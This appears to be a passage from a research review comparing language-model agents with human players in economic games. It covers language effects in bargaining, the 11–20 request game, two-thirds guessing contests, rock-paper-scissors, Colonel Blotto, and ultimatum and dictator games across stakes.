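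| Rounds, Punjabi | +0.59* | +0.24 | +0.17 | −0.17* |

The two rewordings seem to have had 120 games per language instead of 360, which makes small effects harder to detect. Lower acceptance in Gujarati and Punjabi was still significant in every version, and it was the only result that was. Punjabi first offers were always lower than English ones, but the difference was significant in only two of the four versions. Negotiations were not consistently longer than in English, and with the native-script instruction they were significantly shorter in all three Indian languages.

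Phrasing seems to affect acceptance too, although Sinha and colleagues conclude that the language of interaction drives the effects and the phrasing does not. The first rewording, which replaced one English sentence with another that means the same thing, lowered acceptance in Punjabi from 86.7 to 70.0 per cent. That drop of almost 17 points is larger than the original difference between English and Punjabi, which was 6.4 points.

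### Comprehension, translation or norms

Changing the language can alter an agent's choices for at least three reasons. The agent may understand or reason less well in that language, the translated text may describe a slightly different game, or the language may bring different ideas about what is fair or polite. Each can produce the same drop in acceptance, so telling them apart requires extra experiments.

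Games with a right answer are the best test of comprehension, because a norm of fairness can't explain a mistake in a game like noughts and crosses. In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had three small models each play against itself, with the two sides reading the same game in different languages. They used six games and eight languages, and native speakers checked the translations. All three models played best in English on average, and Hebrew was consistently among the weakest languages. Each model usually won more in the languages in which it scored higher on a general knowledge test, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.92.

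They then changed only the language in which Google's Gemma 4 reasoned. When it played noughts and crosses in German, its losses exceeded its wins by 22 per cent of all games. When it read the game in German but reasoned in English, its wins exceeded its losses by 20 per cent, which closed 89 per cent of the gap between its performance in German and its performance entirely in English. The same change closed 60.5 per cent of the gap in a game of connecting pieces across a board, but helped much less in a simple form of poker. A model can therefore understand a description in a language well enough and still reason poorly in that language.

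Models are most likely to misunderstand prompts in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. *Lost in translation?*, a 2026 conference paper by Powell and colleagues cited by Han and colleagues, reports that models change their strategic behaviour when prompted in such languages. Experiments in these languages need a comprehension check, such as asking the agent what each player would receive after a given pair of moves.

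Researchers can measure the effect of translation by commissioning several independent translations into the same language. If agents' choices differ as much between two Punjabi versions as between Punjabi and English, the difference is due to the wording rather than the language.

*Norms* are the hardest to isolate. One approach is to keep the input fixed and change the language the model reasons in. Touchent (2026) did this in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, with nine models advising a nuclear-armed country on whether to attack a defenceless opponent. With an English prompt, an instruction to reason in Japanese cut the launch rate from 93 to 37 per cent. The models also began to write about moral costs and millions of lives, which the prompt had not mentioned. Misreading is unlikely to explain the change, because the scenario was in English both times. But five of the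 nine models recommended a launch in nearly every condition, whatever the language.

Changing the reasoning language improved play in one experiment and changed the agents' apparent values in the other. A bargaining experiment that used only this method could not show which effect had occurred. Researchers would also need to give the agent a task with a right answer, to check whether it reasoned equally well in both languages.

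Some evidence from outside games suggests that the language of a prompt can evoke cultural norms. *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which models gave more relationship-focused answers to Chinese prompts and more individualistic answers to English ones. Other differences have no obvious cultural explanation. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), models decided how much money would compensate a user for an inconvenience, such as lost time. Switching from English to another language almost always raised the amount, sometimes by up to a hundredfold. Differences in the cost of living did not clearly explain the pattern.

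The bargaining experiment deals best with translation problems. Its rules stayed in English, so mistranslated rules, or agents' failure to understand translated ones, cannot explain the main results. The native-script version controls for this less fully because it translated the language instruction. Poor comprehension could still have affected the results, since the agents had to read and write offers in Gujarati or Punjabi. The language check shows only that they wrote in the right language, not whether they understood each other.

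The design also doesn't isolate norms, because "You speak and bargain only in Punjabi" gives the model a persona as well as a language. A model might respond by imitating a stereotype of a Punjabi trader, which it could do in English too. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compares the effects of persona and language in personal advice, across 600 questions and 12 languages, and finds that they affect a model's style differently. In the bargaining games, researchers could separate the two by describing an agent as a Punjabi speaker but having it bargain in English.

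### The human side

People's decisions can also change with the language of the task, which psychologists call the *foreign language effect*. Among the Hadza, a multilingual people in Tanzania who have historically lived by foraging, researchers found that language had large effects on choices about risk and also affected responses to moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person for others. These tasks involve no bargaining partner, so they don't show whether a bilingual person would make a lower offer in one language than in the other.

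In the review by Oosterbeek and colleagues described earlier, average ultimatum offers in different societies ranged from about a quarter of the sum to about half. The 5-unit difference between the agents' English and Punjabi offers is small compared with that range. But differences between societies also reflect how people live and trade, and changing the language of a prompt doesn't change that for an agent.

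On some averages, the Indian-language agents can look more human than the English ones. The Punjabi agents' average offer of 38.0 was slightly closer to that review's human average of 40 per cent than the English agents' 43.3, and the Gujarati agents' non-acceptance rate of 15.6 per cent almost matched the human rejection rate of 16 per cent. This is weak evidence that the agents resemble humans, since the agents could haggle and the human figures come from many countries.

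González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja studied culture more directly, by building agents to represent particular non-Western populations and having them play the dictator and ultimatum games. The agents' behaviour varied substantially between cultures. This experiment tests how well a model can represent a described population, not whether bargaining in Punjabi makes an agent behave like a Punjabi speaker.

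Sinha and colleagues did not have native speakers play the games in their Indian-language experiment, so there are no human results to compare with the agents', and they warn against reading the results as evidence about real communities. A direct comparison would randomly assign people who speak both Punjabi and English to play in one of the two languages, with the same rules and chances to haggle as the agents. If people's acceptance rate were the same in both languages, the agents' lower acceptance rate in Punjabi would be a difference from human behavior, even if the agents' average matched the human average.

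## How far ahead agents think: the 11–20 request game and related contests

A low offer in a bargaining game can come from selfishness, or from a mistaken guess about what the other side will accept. The economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein designed the *11–20 money request game* in 2012 to isolate the guessing. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels between 11 and 20, and each receives what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more. These are one player's earnings for the four highest requests:

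| Player's request | Other asks for 20 | Other asks for 19 | Other asks for 18 | Other asks for 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 19 | **39** | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| 18 | 18 | **38** | 18 | 18 |
| 17 | 17 | 17 | **37** | 17 |

*Level-k reasoning* describes how a player might work through this table. A level-0 player asks for 20, the obvious option. A level-1 player expects the other player to ask for 20 and makes the best reply, 19. A level-2 player expects 19 and asks for 18, and a level-3 player asks for 17. In general, a level-k player makes the best reply to a level-(k − 1) player.

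The chain has no stopping point, because every request except 11 has a number just below it that beats it. In equilibrium, players therefore choose at random. A request of *x* earns, on average, *x* plus 20 times the chance that the other player asks for *x* + 1. Every number in use must average 20 shekels, the amount a request of 20 guarantees. For 19 to do so, the other player must ask for 20 with a 5 per cent chance. The same calculation gives 10 per cent for 19, 15 for 18, 20 for 17 and 25 for 16, which leaves 25 per cent for 15.

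Arad and Rubinstein's 108 participants typically asked for 17, which suggests three steps of reasoning. A choice of 20 is harder to interpret, because a cautious player may reason through every step and still prefer a guaranteed 20 shekels.

### Eight models from early 2024

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) had each of eight models play the game in 1,000 separate sessions. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, but its data date from February to April 2024, so the models tested are now several generations behind.

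Most of the models chose 19 or 20, two or three levels of reasoning below the typical person. GPT-4 chose 19 every time, so two GPT-4 agents playing each other would earn 19 shekels each, one less than either could guarantee by choosing 20. GPT-3.5 was the exception. Its requests averaged 15.5 and were spread across the whole range.

To compare whole distributions, Gao and colleagues used the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. Let *P*(*x*) be the share of people who ask for *x*, *Q*(*x*) the model's share, and *M*(*x*) the average of the two. The divergence is

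½ Σ *P*(*x*) ln[*P*(*x*)/*M*(*x*)] + ½ Σ *Q*(*x*) ln[*Q*(*x*)/*M*(*x*)]

The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and ln 2, about 0.693, if they have no number in common. About 12 per cent of people asked for 19. If a model always asks for 19, *M*(19) is 0.56. The model's sum is then ln(1/0.56) = 0.580, and the people's sum is 0.12 ln(0.12/0.56) + 0.88 ln 2 = 0.425. The average of the two sums is 0.50, which is GPT-4's score.

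| Model | Divergence from people |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.394 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.417 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.423 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.475 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.490 |
| GPT-4 | 0.503 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.503 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.563 |

All eight models differ significantly from people. Gao and colleagues established this by shuffling the labels "human" and "model" 10,000 times and checking how often chance produced a divergence as large. Bigger models were no closer to people, and in both Llama families and at OpenAI the smaller model was closer. However, the measure ignores the order of the requests, so moving a model's answers from 16 to 12 would leave its score unchanged if equal shares of people chose those two numbers.

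A low request does not necessarily reflect deep reasoning. GPT-3.5 often justified requests of 12, 15 or 16 by wrongly claiming that they gave the highest possible payoff. A request of 12 counts as level 8 in the level-k model, but here this choice came from misreading the rules. Both Claude models sometimes reversed the bonus rule, expecting a bonus for requesting one shekel more than the other player.

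Two variants of the game test whether agents respond to changes in the rules as people do. In the *cycle* version, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other asks for 11. This makes 20 a more attractive starting point, and people choose 19 more often. GPT-3.5 moved towards 12 instead, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change. In the *costless* version, every number from 11 to 19 guarantees 17 shekels, so asking for less than 19 costs nothing extra. People's choices barely changed, whereas GPT-3.5 switched to asking for 19 every time. GPT-4 had explained its usual choice of 19 as an aversion to losses, yet it still chose 19 in this version.

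The models' answers also changed over time. When Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment in October 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet's average request had fallen from 19.99 to 19.03. Almost every answer had moved from level 0 to level 1, and the divergence between the two runs was 0.60, although Gao and colleagues describe the models' changes as small.

### Languages, roles and borrowed identities

Gao and colleagues also translated the game into Chinese, Spanish and German. The table shows the average request, with the divergence from people's requests in brackets.

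| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 19.00 (0.503) | 15.51 (0.417) |
| Chinese | 19.99 (0.565) | 17.51 (0.382) |
| Spanish | 19.15 (0.449) | 15.11 (0.616) |
| German | 19.01 (0.485) | 18.09 (0.478) |
| English, "rational player" | 19.00 (0.503) | 15.26 (0.535) |
| English, "human player" | 19.00 (0.503) | 15.27 (0.528) |

When prompted in Chinese, GPT-4 chose 20 instead of 19, which is one level of reasoning lower, while GPT-3.5's average moved closer to the human choice. GPT-3.5's average was closer to 17 in German than in English, but its German answers overall were less like people's. Wording may explain part of the German result. The English prompt ends by asking what amount the player would request, while the German one asks how much money the player would like, which encourages a higher number.

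Telling GPT-3.5 to be a human player made its answers less like people's. They clustered around 15, and did so almost identically when the prompt called it a rational player, so a researcher using the two labels to simulate different kinds of people would have got nearly the same results from both.

Giving agents more detailed personas did not help either. Gao and colleagues recruited 143 Americans through the online research platform Prolific and recorded their choices and their age, gender, race, income, education, religion, and marital and employment status. They generally reasoned less deeply than the original 108 participants. Agents given the same demographic details did not reproduce the participants' answers, and the models' answers became no more varied.

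### Attempts to correct the answers

Asking a model to think step by step, to take a deep breath, or to treat the task as important to the user's career had little effect on the largest models. Gao and colleagues reasonably conclude that such prompts mostly fail, though some partly worked on smaller models. The deep-breath prompt cut Llama 3 8B's divergence from 0.394 to 0.185, and the career prompt cut it to 0.224. The career prompt also cut Llama 2 7B's divergence from 0.475 to 0.207. All three results still differ significantly from people's, and the deep-breath prompt pushed Llama 2 7B towards very low requests that people rarely make.

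Examples worked mainly because the models copied them. When shown three sample answers, the models generally chose numbers close to those. Giving GPT-4 the original research paper reduced its divergence to 0.128. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on a large body of human choices from psychology experiments, had a divergence of 0.201, so training on other human experiments did not carry over fully to this one.

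The only model that passed was a version of GPT-4o that Gao and colleagues had *fine-tuned*, or trained further, on 108 answers that matched the published distribution, with reasons reconstructed from the paper. Its divergence fell to 0.015, which was small enough to be due to chance under the shuffling test. Gao and colleagues doubt that it learned to reason like a person, because it was tested on the same answers it had been trained to give. The match was also unstable, since by October the model's average request had risen from 17.4 to 17.9 and its spread had narrowed. The cycle version would have been a better test, because a model that had learned how people think should choose 19 more often there without further training. A later section covers other attempts at correction.

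### Could the models recite the game?

Gao and colleagues chose the 11–20 game partly because models were less likely to have memorised it. To check, they asked each model 100 times for the game's instructions. They did the same for a much older game in which players guess two-thirds of the average number. The models described the guessing game correctly in 75 to 100 per cent of attempts. Claude 3 Sonnet described the 11–20 game correctly in 2.9 per cent of attempts, and the other models never did.

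The contrast supports the idea that success in famous games comes partly from memory. It is weaker evidence that the models had never seen the 11–20 game, because a model that can't recite the rules from a title may still recognise them when it reads them. Knowing the rules is also different from knowing what people chose. Bin Tareaf's 2026 rerun of the game, described later, addresses the same question by changing the payoffs and examining the agents' choices.

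### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In the guessing game, also called a *beauty contest*, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. Someone who expects random guesses, averaging 50, should pick 33.3. Someone who expects everyone else to pick 33.3 should pick 22.2, and the next step is 14.8. If every player reasons without limit, they all pick 0. In the classic experiment by Rosemarie Nagel, people's first guesses averaged 36.7.

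In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on 16 versions of the game, with 50 responses per scenario. The versions differed in their rules and in how they described the opponents. The models adjusted to these changes in the expected directions and chose lower numbers than people had in earlier experiments. Teo, whose experiment with Qwen models appeared in the section on public goods, summarises the gap as guesses of about 18 for the models and 37 for people.

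A lower guess is not always better. If a large group's guesses average 36.7, the winning number is about 24.5. A guess of 18 is closer to that than the average person's guess, but it is too low. Alekseenko and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that the models overestimate how deeply other players think.

With two players, neither needs to predict the other's guess. The target is two-thirds of the average of the two guesses, so it is always closer to the lower one. If the guesses are 10 and 30, the target is 13.3 and 10 wins. Choosing 0 therefore always wins or ties, so it is a *weakly dominant* strategy. All five models failed to identify this strategy.

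People often fail in this way too. In an experiment by Grosskopf and Nagel that Alekseenko and colleagues use for comparison, only 10 per cent of students and 37 per cent of professionals attending academic conferences on decision-making chose 0 in the two-player game. These results don't support the news site PsyPost's article *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, which presents the failure as a fundamental difference from human thinking. The models are odd because they follow the familiar chain of reasoning further than most people do, yet miss a shortcut that makes the chain unnecessary.

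### One model, one level

Teo tested how far the size and settings of Qwen 2.5 models determine how far ahead they think. The 360 combinations covered six sizes, five temperatures, two levels of numerical compression, two kinds of training and three framings. In the guessing game, models of each size gave mostly one or two numbers. People's guesses cluster around 22 to 33 and around 50 and above, and no single model reproduced both clusters.

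Raising the temperature widened the spread around the number a model chose most often, but did not create a second cluster. Mixing agents with different settings came closer to the human spread, raising a measure of relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people. This fits the view that people's choices vary because they reason to different depths, and that random noise in one model cannot reproduce this variety.

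Teo also concludes that larger models reason more deeply, but the guessing data support this only weakly. Two of the six sizes break the pattern. The other four fall in the predicted order, which would happen by chance one time in 24, matching the reported p-value of 0.042. One exception is the largest model, which chose 44.4 at every temperature. That is two steps of reasoning if the count starts at 100 (two-thirds of two-thirds of 100), but less than one if it starts at 50. The other exception, the 3-billion-parameter model, guessed about 0.9 when its stored numbers were heavily compressed and 44.5 when they were less compressed. By the usual count, this change in storage took it from near-perfect strategic reasoning to almost none.

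The claim that agents are "static" players rests mainly on their steady contributions in the public goods game described earlier. But when the largest model was told what the rest of the group gave on average, it raised its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 points for each extra point, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. It also gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more, out of 20, when the game had an uncertain end instead of a known one. Yet it hardly reacted to reaching the last round. Teo infers that the model recalls a response suited to the type of game rather than working out what to do at each point.

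Steady contributions alone don't establish this, because agents that respond to the group can also contribute steadily. For example, if four identical agents each give 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average contribution, and all start at 10, each keeps giving 10, because 4 + 6 = 10. Human groups include free-riders who can disappoint the rest, but a group of four copies of one model may not. The agents' failure to react to the final round is stronger evidence, although it may apply only to smaller models, since Teo cites a benchmark in which more capable models defected when they knew which round was the last.

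### Novices and experts

Telling LLM agents to play as novices or experts might supply the missing variety, if it produced the right differences. Human data from the two-player guessing game can be used to check this, since students' guesses averaged 36 and professionals' averaged 22. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (2025) compares LLM agents with these two groups. It uses the two-player game because having read about the many-player version is less likely to bias the models' choices there. A convincing "expert" agent would have to guess lower than a "student" agent and choose 0 more often, but still choose another number most of the time.

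The closest instructions with reported results are the "rational" and "human" roles in the 11–20 game, where the label made no difference to GPT-4 and the two labels had almost the same effect on GPT-3.5. Describing the *opponent* as more or less skilled is a separate manipulation, and people respond to it too. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports that people chose lower numbers against language models than against other people, and that those who could solve the two-player game were especially likely to adapt. An agent simulating a skilled player should therefore adjust to its opponent more than one simulating a beginner.

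### Programs that describe how players choose

Guessing games played once show little about how a player learns. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used rock-paper-scissors to study learning. They took existing data on 411 people, who had made 129,087 choices against 15 computer opponents, and had four models play the same opponents under closely matched instructions. Each model made 90,000 choices, playing 20 games of 300 rounds against each opponent. A win scored 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1.

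The equilibrium is to choose each move a third of the time, which prevents an opponent from finding a pattern but wins only a third of the rounds. The computer opponents had patterns. Some followed a fixed rule 90 per cent of the time, such as playing whatever would have beaten the other player's last move. Others looked for patterns in their opponent's play and countered them.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 beat the fixed-rule opponents more often than people did. They found the patterns sooner, though people eventually reached a similar win rate. GPT OSS 120B, an openly available model, got worse as the game went on, possibly because it struggled to use a long history. People and GPT OSS 120B did no better than chance against the three most complex opponents, while the other three models failed to beat chance only against the hardest one.

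Wang and colleagues then used a tool called AlphaEvolve to search for short computer programs that predict each player's next move. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, and the tool fits the new program to the data and keeps versions that predict well or are simple. The researchers picked the simplest program whose predictive score was within 0.005 of the best. For both people and models, the chosen program tracked which moves had worked well and made predictions about the opponent.

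The programs differed in how they made that prediction:

| Player | What the program records about the opponent |
|---|---|
| People, GPT OSS 120B | How often it plays each move (3 numbers) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | How often each move follows each previous move (3 × 3) |
| GPT-5.1 | A larger table with one more condition (3 × 3 × 3) |

Suppose an opponent cycles through rock, paper and scissors. It plays each move equally often, so counting its moves doesn't help predict the next one, but recording what follows rock shows the cycle at once. The human program could still learn to beat this opponent, though more slowly, because it also records how well each response scored after each pair of previous moves. That would fit people's slower improvement and similar final win rate.

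Wang and colleagues describe the stronger models as capable of deeper strategic behaviour than people. But every program they found is at level 1 by the level-k count, because none takes into account that the opponent may be predicting its own moves. The models' advantage is that their records are more detailed. The models also received the history in their prompts, whereas people had to remember hundreds of rounds.

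Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the programs are hypotheses about how players choose. The human program also describes an average, so if some people track one pattern and others track another, it could look simpler than any individual's decision rule. Still, the human program predicted the models' choices significantly worse than the models' own programs did, and the models' programs predicted people's choices significantly worse than the human program did. This is direct evidence, which win rates alone could not have provided, that people and the models use different decision rules.

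### A game in which people stayed ahead

In a *Colonel Blotto* game, two players divide limited resources among several contests and try to win most of them. For *Not Yet* (2026), Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues collected entries from more than 200 people in late 2025. Each entry divided 100 campaign trips among nine states, and whoever sent more trips to a state won it. Every entry played every other. One tournament had only human entries, a second added entries from popular language models, and a third had equal numbers of human and model entries.

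People took all ten top places in each tournament. The entry that won the first two tournaments sent 4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5 and 13 trips to the nine states. It beats an even split of 11 trips per state by winning five states and losing the other four. The 3 to 5 trips it sends to each of those four can still win them against players who send only one or two. The models tended to submit simpler, more stereotyped divisions. Dagaev and colleagues found that more steps of reasoning helped only up to the right depth, and going further gave no clear advantage over primitive strategies.

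The organisers advertised through YouTube and their own social networks, and 54 per cent of participants came from mathematics, computing, engineering or the natural sciences. The result shows that this atypical, self-selected group could outplay the models, but it does not show whether the models resemble the public.

### Shallower or deeper than people?

Model generation explains some of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 did no better than chance in an earlier ten-round rock-paper-scissors experiment and that GPT-4 did worse than people, while GPT-5.1 and both Gemini models now do better than people. However, the earlier and newer experiments also used games of different lengths, and the Blotto entries came from late 2025, when models were already winning at rock-paper-scissors.

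GPT-4o is a better test because it played both of the games that seem to conflict. In the 11–20 game, its score exactly matched that of a model that always asks for 19, one step from the starting point. In the guessing game, it was among the models that went more steps than people. The model's age cannot explain the difference between these two results.

Familiarity is a plausible explanation. Textbooks work through the guessing game from 50 towards 0, so a model can move closer to equilibrium by repeating what it has read. The 11–20 game is less well known, and its equilibrium is a set of probabilities, which is harder to recall or give in a single answer. Blotto has many possible divisions and no single correct one. But these games also differ in difficulty, so the evidence doesn't show that memory is the cause.

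How far ahead people seem to think also varies between games. A guess of 36.7 is less than one step below 50, whereas a request of 17 is three steps below 20, so depth does not appear to be a fixed trait. Alekseenko and colleagues cite human research that found such variation between families of games. The claim that an agent thinks "deeper than people" is therefore meaningful only for a specific game and group of people.

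Playing well is also different from playing like a person. *BehaviorBench* (2026) has models play the guessing game against recorded human guesses, so to win they must predict how far ahead people will think. An agent could do this perfectly and still be a poor substitute for a person, because it would choose the winning number every time, which people do not.

### A bounded-rationality explanation

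Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, offers a general account of why models and people diverge. It writes a person's choice as

*y*(human) = *y*(strategic) + δ

where *y*(strategic) is what a standard model of the game prescribes and δ is a systematic departure from it. *Bounded rationality* is the idea that people have limited attention, memory and time, and rely on shortcuts. On this account, δ results from those limits. A language model that has read the solution to a famous game retrieves it without facing the same limits, so its δ should be close to zero. In an unfamiliar game, the model has limits of its own, such as the length of text it can process, and should depart from theory in a different way from people.

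This account would explain why models guess lower than people in a guessing contest and behave differently in the 11–20 game. But it doesn't easily explain the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where in theory players should defect, yet GPT-3.5 cooperated much more often than people did. Teo's own table of earlier studies includes this result, in which GPT-3.5's δ was larger than the human one. Training that encourages models to be helpful and fair might be responsible, but then the model's choice needs an extra term too.

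Teo also allows the baseline, *y*(strategic), to be a level-k prediction when the equilibrium is an implausible description of behaviour. In the 11–20 game, a request of 17 would be fully "strategic", with a δ of zero, under a level-3 baseline but not under an equilibrium baseline. For a fair test, researchers would have to fix the baseline before looking at the data.

Four tests are meant to distinguish a human δ from random noise and from a model's imitation of it:

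- *Dependence on conditions.* The departure should vary with features such as the stakes or whether the opponent is identifiable.
- *Asymmetry.* Departures should lean in the direction that a proposed cause, such as aversion to losses, predicts.
- *Dependence on the past.* In repeated games, a person's earlier choices should help predict the next one even after accounting for the state of the game. A model's should not.
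- *Stability under rewording.* Across at least five paraphrases of the same game, people's departures should stay much the same, while a model's should shift.

The third test may already have a problem. Han and colleagues found that agents' last moves predicted their next moves in the rescaled dilemma, although differences between personas could have produced much of that pattern.

The central claim would fail if a model, given a neutral prompt in a familiar game, departed from theory in a way that passed all four tests. It would also fail if a model's departures in a new game had the same structure as people's. For the second case, Teo asks researchers to search public training data for the game beforehand, so that nobody can dismiss a contrary result as contamination.

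A separate prediction is that people should depart further from theory against a specific, identifiable opponent than against an anonymous group, by at least half a standard deviation. A test would need at least three games, with people and models playing under the same information and incentives. Teo suggests contests in which everyone pays for their effort but only one player wins the prize, because an experimenter can name or hide the opponent without changing the rules. Teo found no published comparison of people and language models in such games.

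## Dividing money: ten models, different stakes, human and AI partners

A proposer in the ultimatum game risks a refusal, unlike the player who divides the money in the dictator game, so comparing a player's choices in the two games helps separate generosity from fear of refusal. One 2026 study compared ten models' choices in both games at rising stakes. Another used only the ultimatum game and told agents whether the other player was a human or an AI.

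### What the gap between the games measures

Suppose a player gives away 20 of 100 rupees in the dictator game. Nobody can refuse, so this is the amount they want to give. Now suppose they expect the responder in the ultimatum game to accept 20 rupees half the time and 40 rupees nine times in ten. Offering 20 earns 0.5 × 80 = 40 rupees on average, and offering 40 earns 0.9 × 60 = 54. If the player raises the offer to 40, the extra 20 rupees are a response to the threat of refusal, which is what economists mean here by strategic behaviour.

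A gap of zero is ambiguous, because someone who already gives half has little reason to offer more. A negative gap is almost always a mistake. A player who prefers to give away 49 rupees when nobody can refuse, but offers 22 when the partner can, is proposing a split they like less and running a greater risk of getting nothing.

### High stakes in Indian villages

The human results come from *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011). The researchers ran the game in villages in north-east India, where wages were low enough for them to offer very large stakes. The 916 participants played for 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees, roughly 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. The researchers wanted to see how responders treat low offers, but proposers seldom make them, so they encouraged low offers in the instructions. They explained that a responder who wants money should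 accept any positive amount, and that the proposer should therefore offer the minimum.

Proposers offered on average 24.2 per cent of the smallest stake and 12.1 per cent of the largest, far below the usual human average of about 40 per cent. As the stakes rose, responders became less likely to reject the same percentage offer, and *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* was the first paper to report rejection rates approaching zero. Only 24 proposers made offers at the largest stake, so the 12.1 per cent average is imprecise.

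### Ten models with the same instructions

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, gave ten models nearly the same instructions and wrote a matching dictator version. They added a fifth stake of 200,000 rupees and told half the agents they already had 493 rupees. Each model answered 150 times in each condition. The paper gives two models the wrong names, according to its list of identifiers.

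The table shows the average percentage offered at the four stakes that people also played for. The last two columns average over those stakes, counting each equally.

| Player | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | Ultimatum average | Dictator average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 24.2 | 17.4 | 14.4 | 12.1 | 17.0 | Not measured |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.5 | 38.9 | 38.7 | 28.1 | 28.6 | 14.8 |
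| GPT-4 | 16.7 | 18.2 | 32.1 | 25.3 | 23.1 | 48.7 |
| GPT-4o | 35.4 | 35.5 | 37.3 | 28.1 | 34.1 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5 (named as GPT-5.1) | 49.7 | 44.3 | 42.6 | 41.8 | 44.6 | 30.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.9 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.8 | 34.6 | 36.6 | 36.9 | 38.2 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 19.0 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 37.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (named as Opus 4.1) | 22.8 | 37.0 | 7.8 | 13.5 | 20.3 | 4.1 |
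| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 37.1 | 38.8 |

Five of the ten models behaved strategically, offering more in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse, than in the dictator game: GPT-3.5 (except at 200,000 rupees), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Opus. Humans usually offer an average of 40 per cent in the ultimatum game and 28 per cent in the dictator game, a gap of 12 points. The gap was 4 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 14 to 16 for the other four models. Andersen and colleagues ran no dictator game, so the human gap with these instructions is unknown.

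GPT-4 and Kimi did the reverse, offering 26 and 31 points less when the responder could refuse. Polachek and colleagues conclude that such models don't understand the strategic side of the game. The wording of the prompts may also explain the lower offers. The ultimatum prompt has five sentences in favor of the smallest possible offer, while the dictator prompt has two. An easily persuaded model would offer less in the ultimatum game for that reason alone. Using neutral instructions in both games would show whether this happened.

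GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet offered more than people at all four stakes, and DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro offered less. However, GPT-5's average offer of 45 per cent would be ordinary in a standard ultimatum game. It is far above the villagers' average because the villagers seem to have been swayed by the advice to offer little, and GPT-5 mostly was not.

A model might ignore the advice because it recognises the game. DeepSeek-R1 wrote out its reasoning, which in two published examples named the ultimatum game and included the finding that people often reject offers below 20 per cent. The reasoning then went back and forth between the instructions and the experimental findings, and both times ended with an offer of 5 of the 20 rupees. Across the whole experiment, though, the model's most common offer was one rupee.

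Only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a steadily smaller share of the stake as the stakes rose, which looks like the human pattern. Much of the decline could be arithmetic. One rupee is 5 per cent of 20 rupees but only 0.5 per cent of 200, so an agent that always offers one rupee will appear to become less generous. Gemini's average offer rose from about 1 rupee at the smallest stake to roughly 20 at the largest.

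The summary figures for Opus are misleading because its offers varied erratically from one stake to another. At 200 rupees it offered more than twice the share that people did, and at 2,000 rupees about half. Yet its average offer was close to people's, and in a regression its offers fell by about 4.4 points for each tenfold increase in the stake, compared with 4.6 for people.

The agents' choices also varied less than people's in some conditions. Sonnet offered exactly 40 per cent of 2,000 rupees in all 300 runs, while people's offers at that stake had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points.

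Small additions to the prompt had large effects. Telling agents that they already had 493 rupees lowered the offers of GPT-4 and Kimi by about 15 points, although initial wealth made no significant difference to people. Polachek and colleagues also tried adding "Respond as if you are human" near the end of the ultimatum prompt, which already opened with almost the same words. The addition raised Kimi's offers by about 30 points and Opus's by 21, and lowered Sonnet's by 7. Opus had nearly matched the villagers before, but now offered about 40 per cent, so the instruction made it less like the people who had played this particular game.

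### Six models, told who the partner is

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) used plainer prompts that gave no advice. Their agents divided $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 in the ultimatum game. An agent either played for itself or advised a human user, and the prompt described the other player as a person or another AI. As responders, the agents named the lowest share they would accept. The researchers ran most combinations 50 or 100 times and discarded incomplete or inconsistent replies.

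The two middle columns of the table show how the average offer changed, in percentage points, after controlling for the stake in the regression. "n.s." marks changes that are not statistically significant.

| Model | Average offer | If the responder is human | If the agent is advising a human | Lowest share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | +6.8 | −10.2 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | −23.6 | −1.1 (n.s.) | 11.8% |
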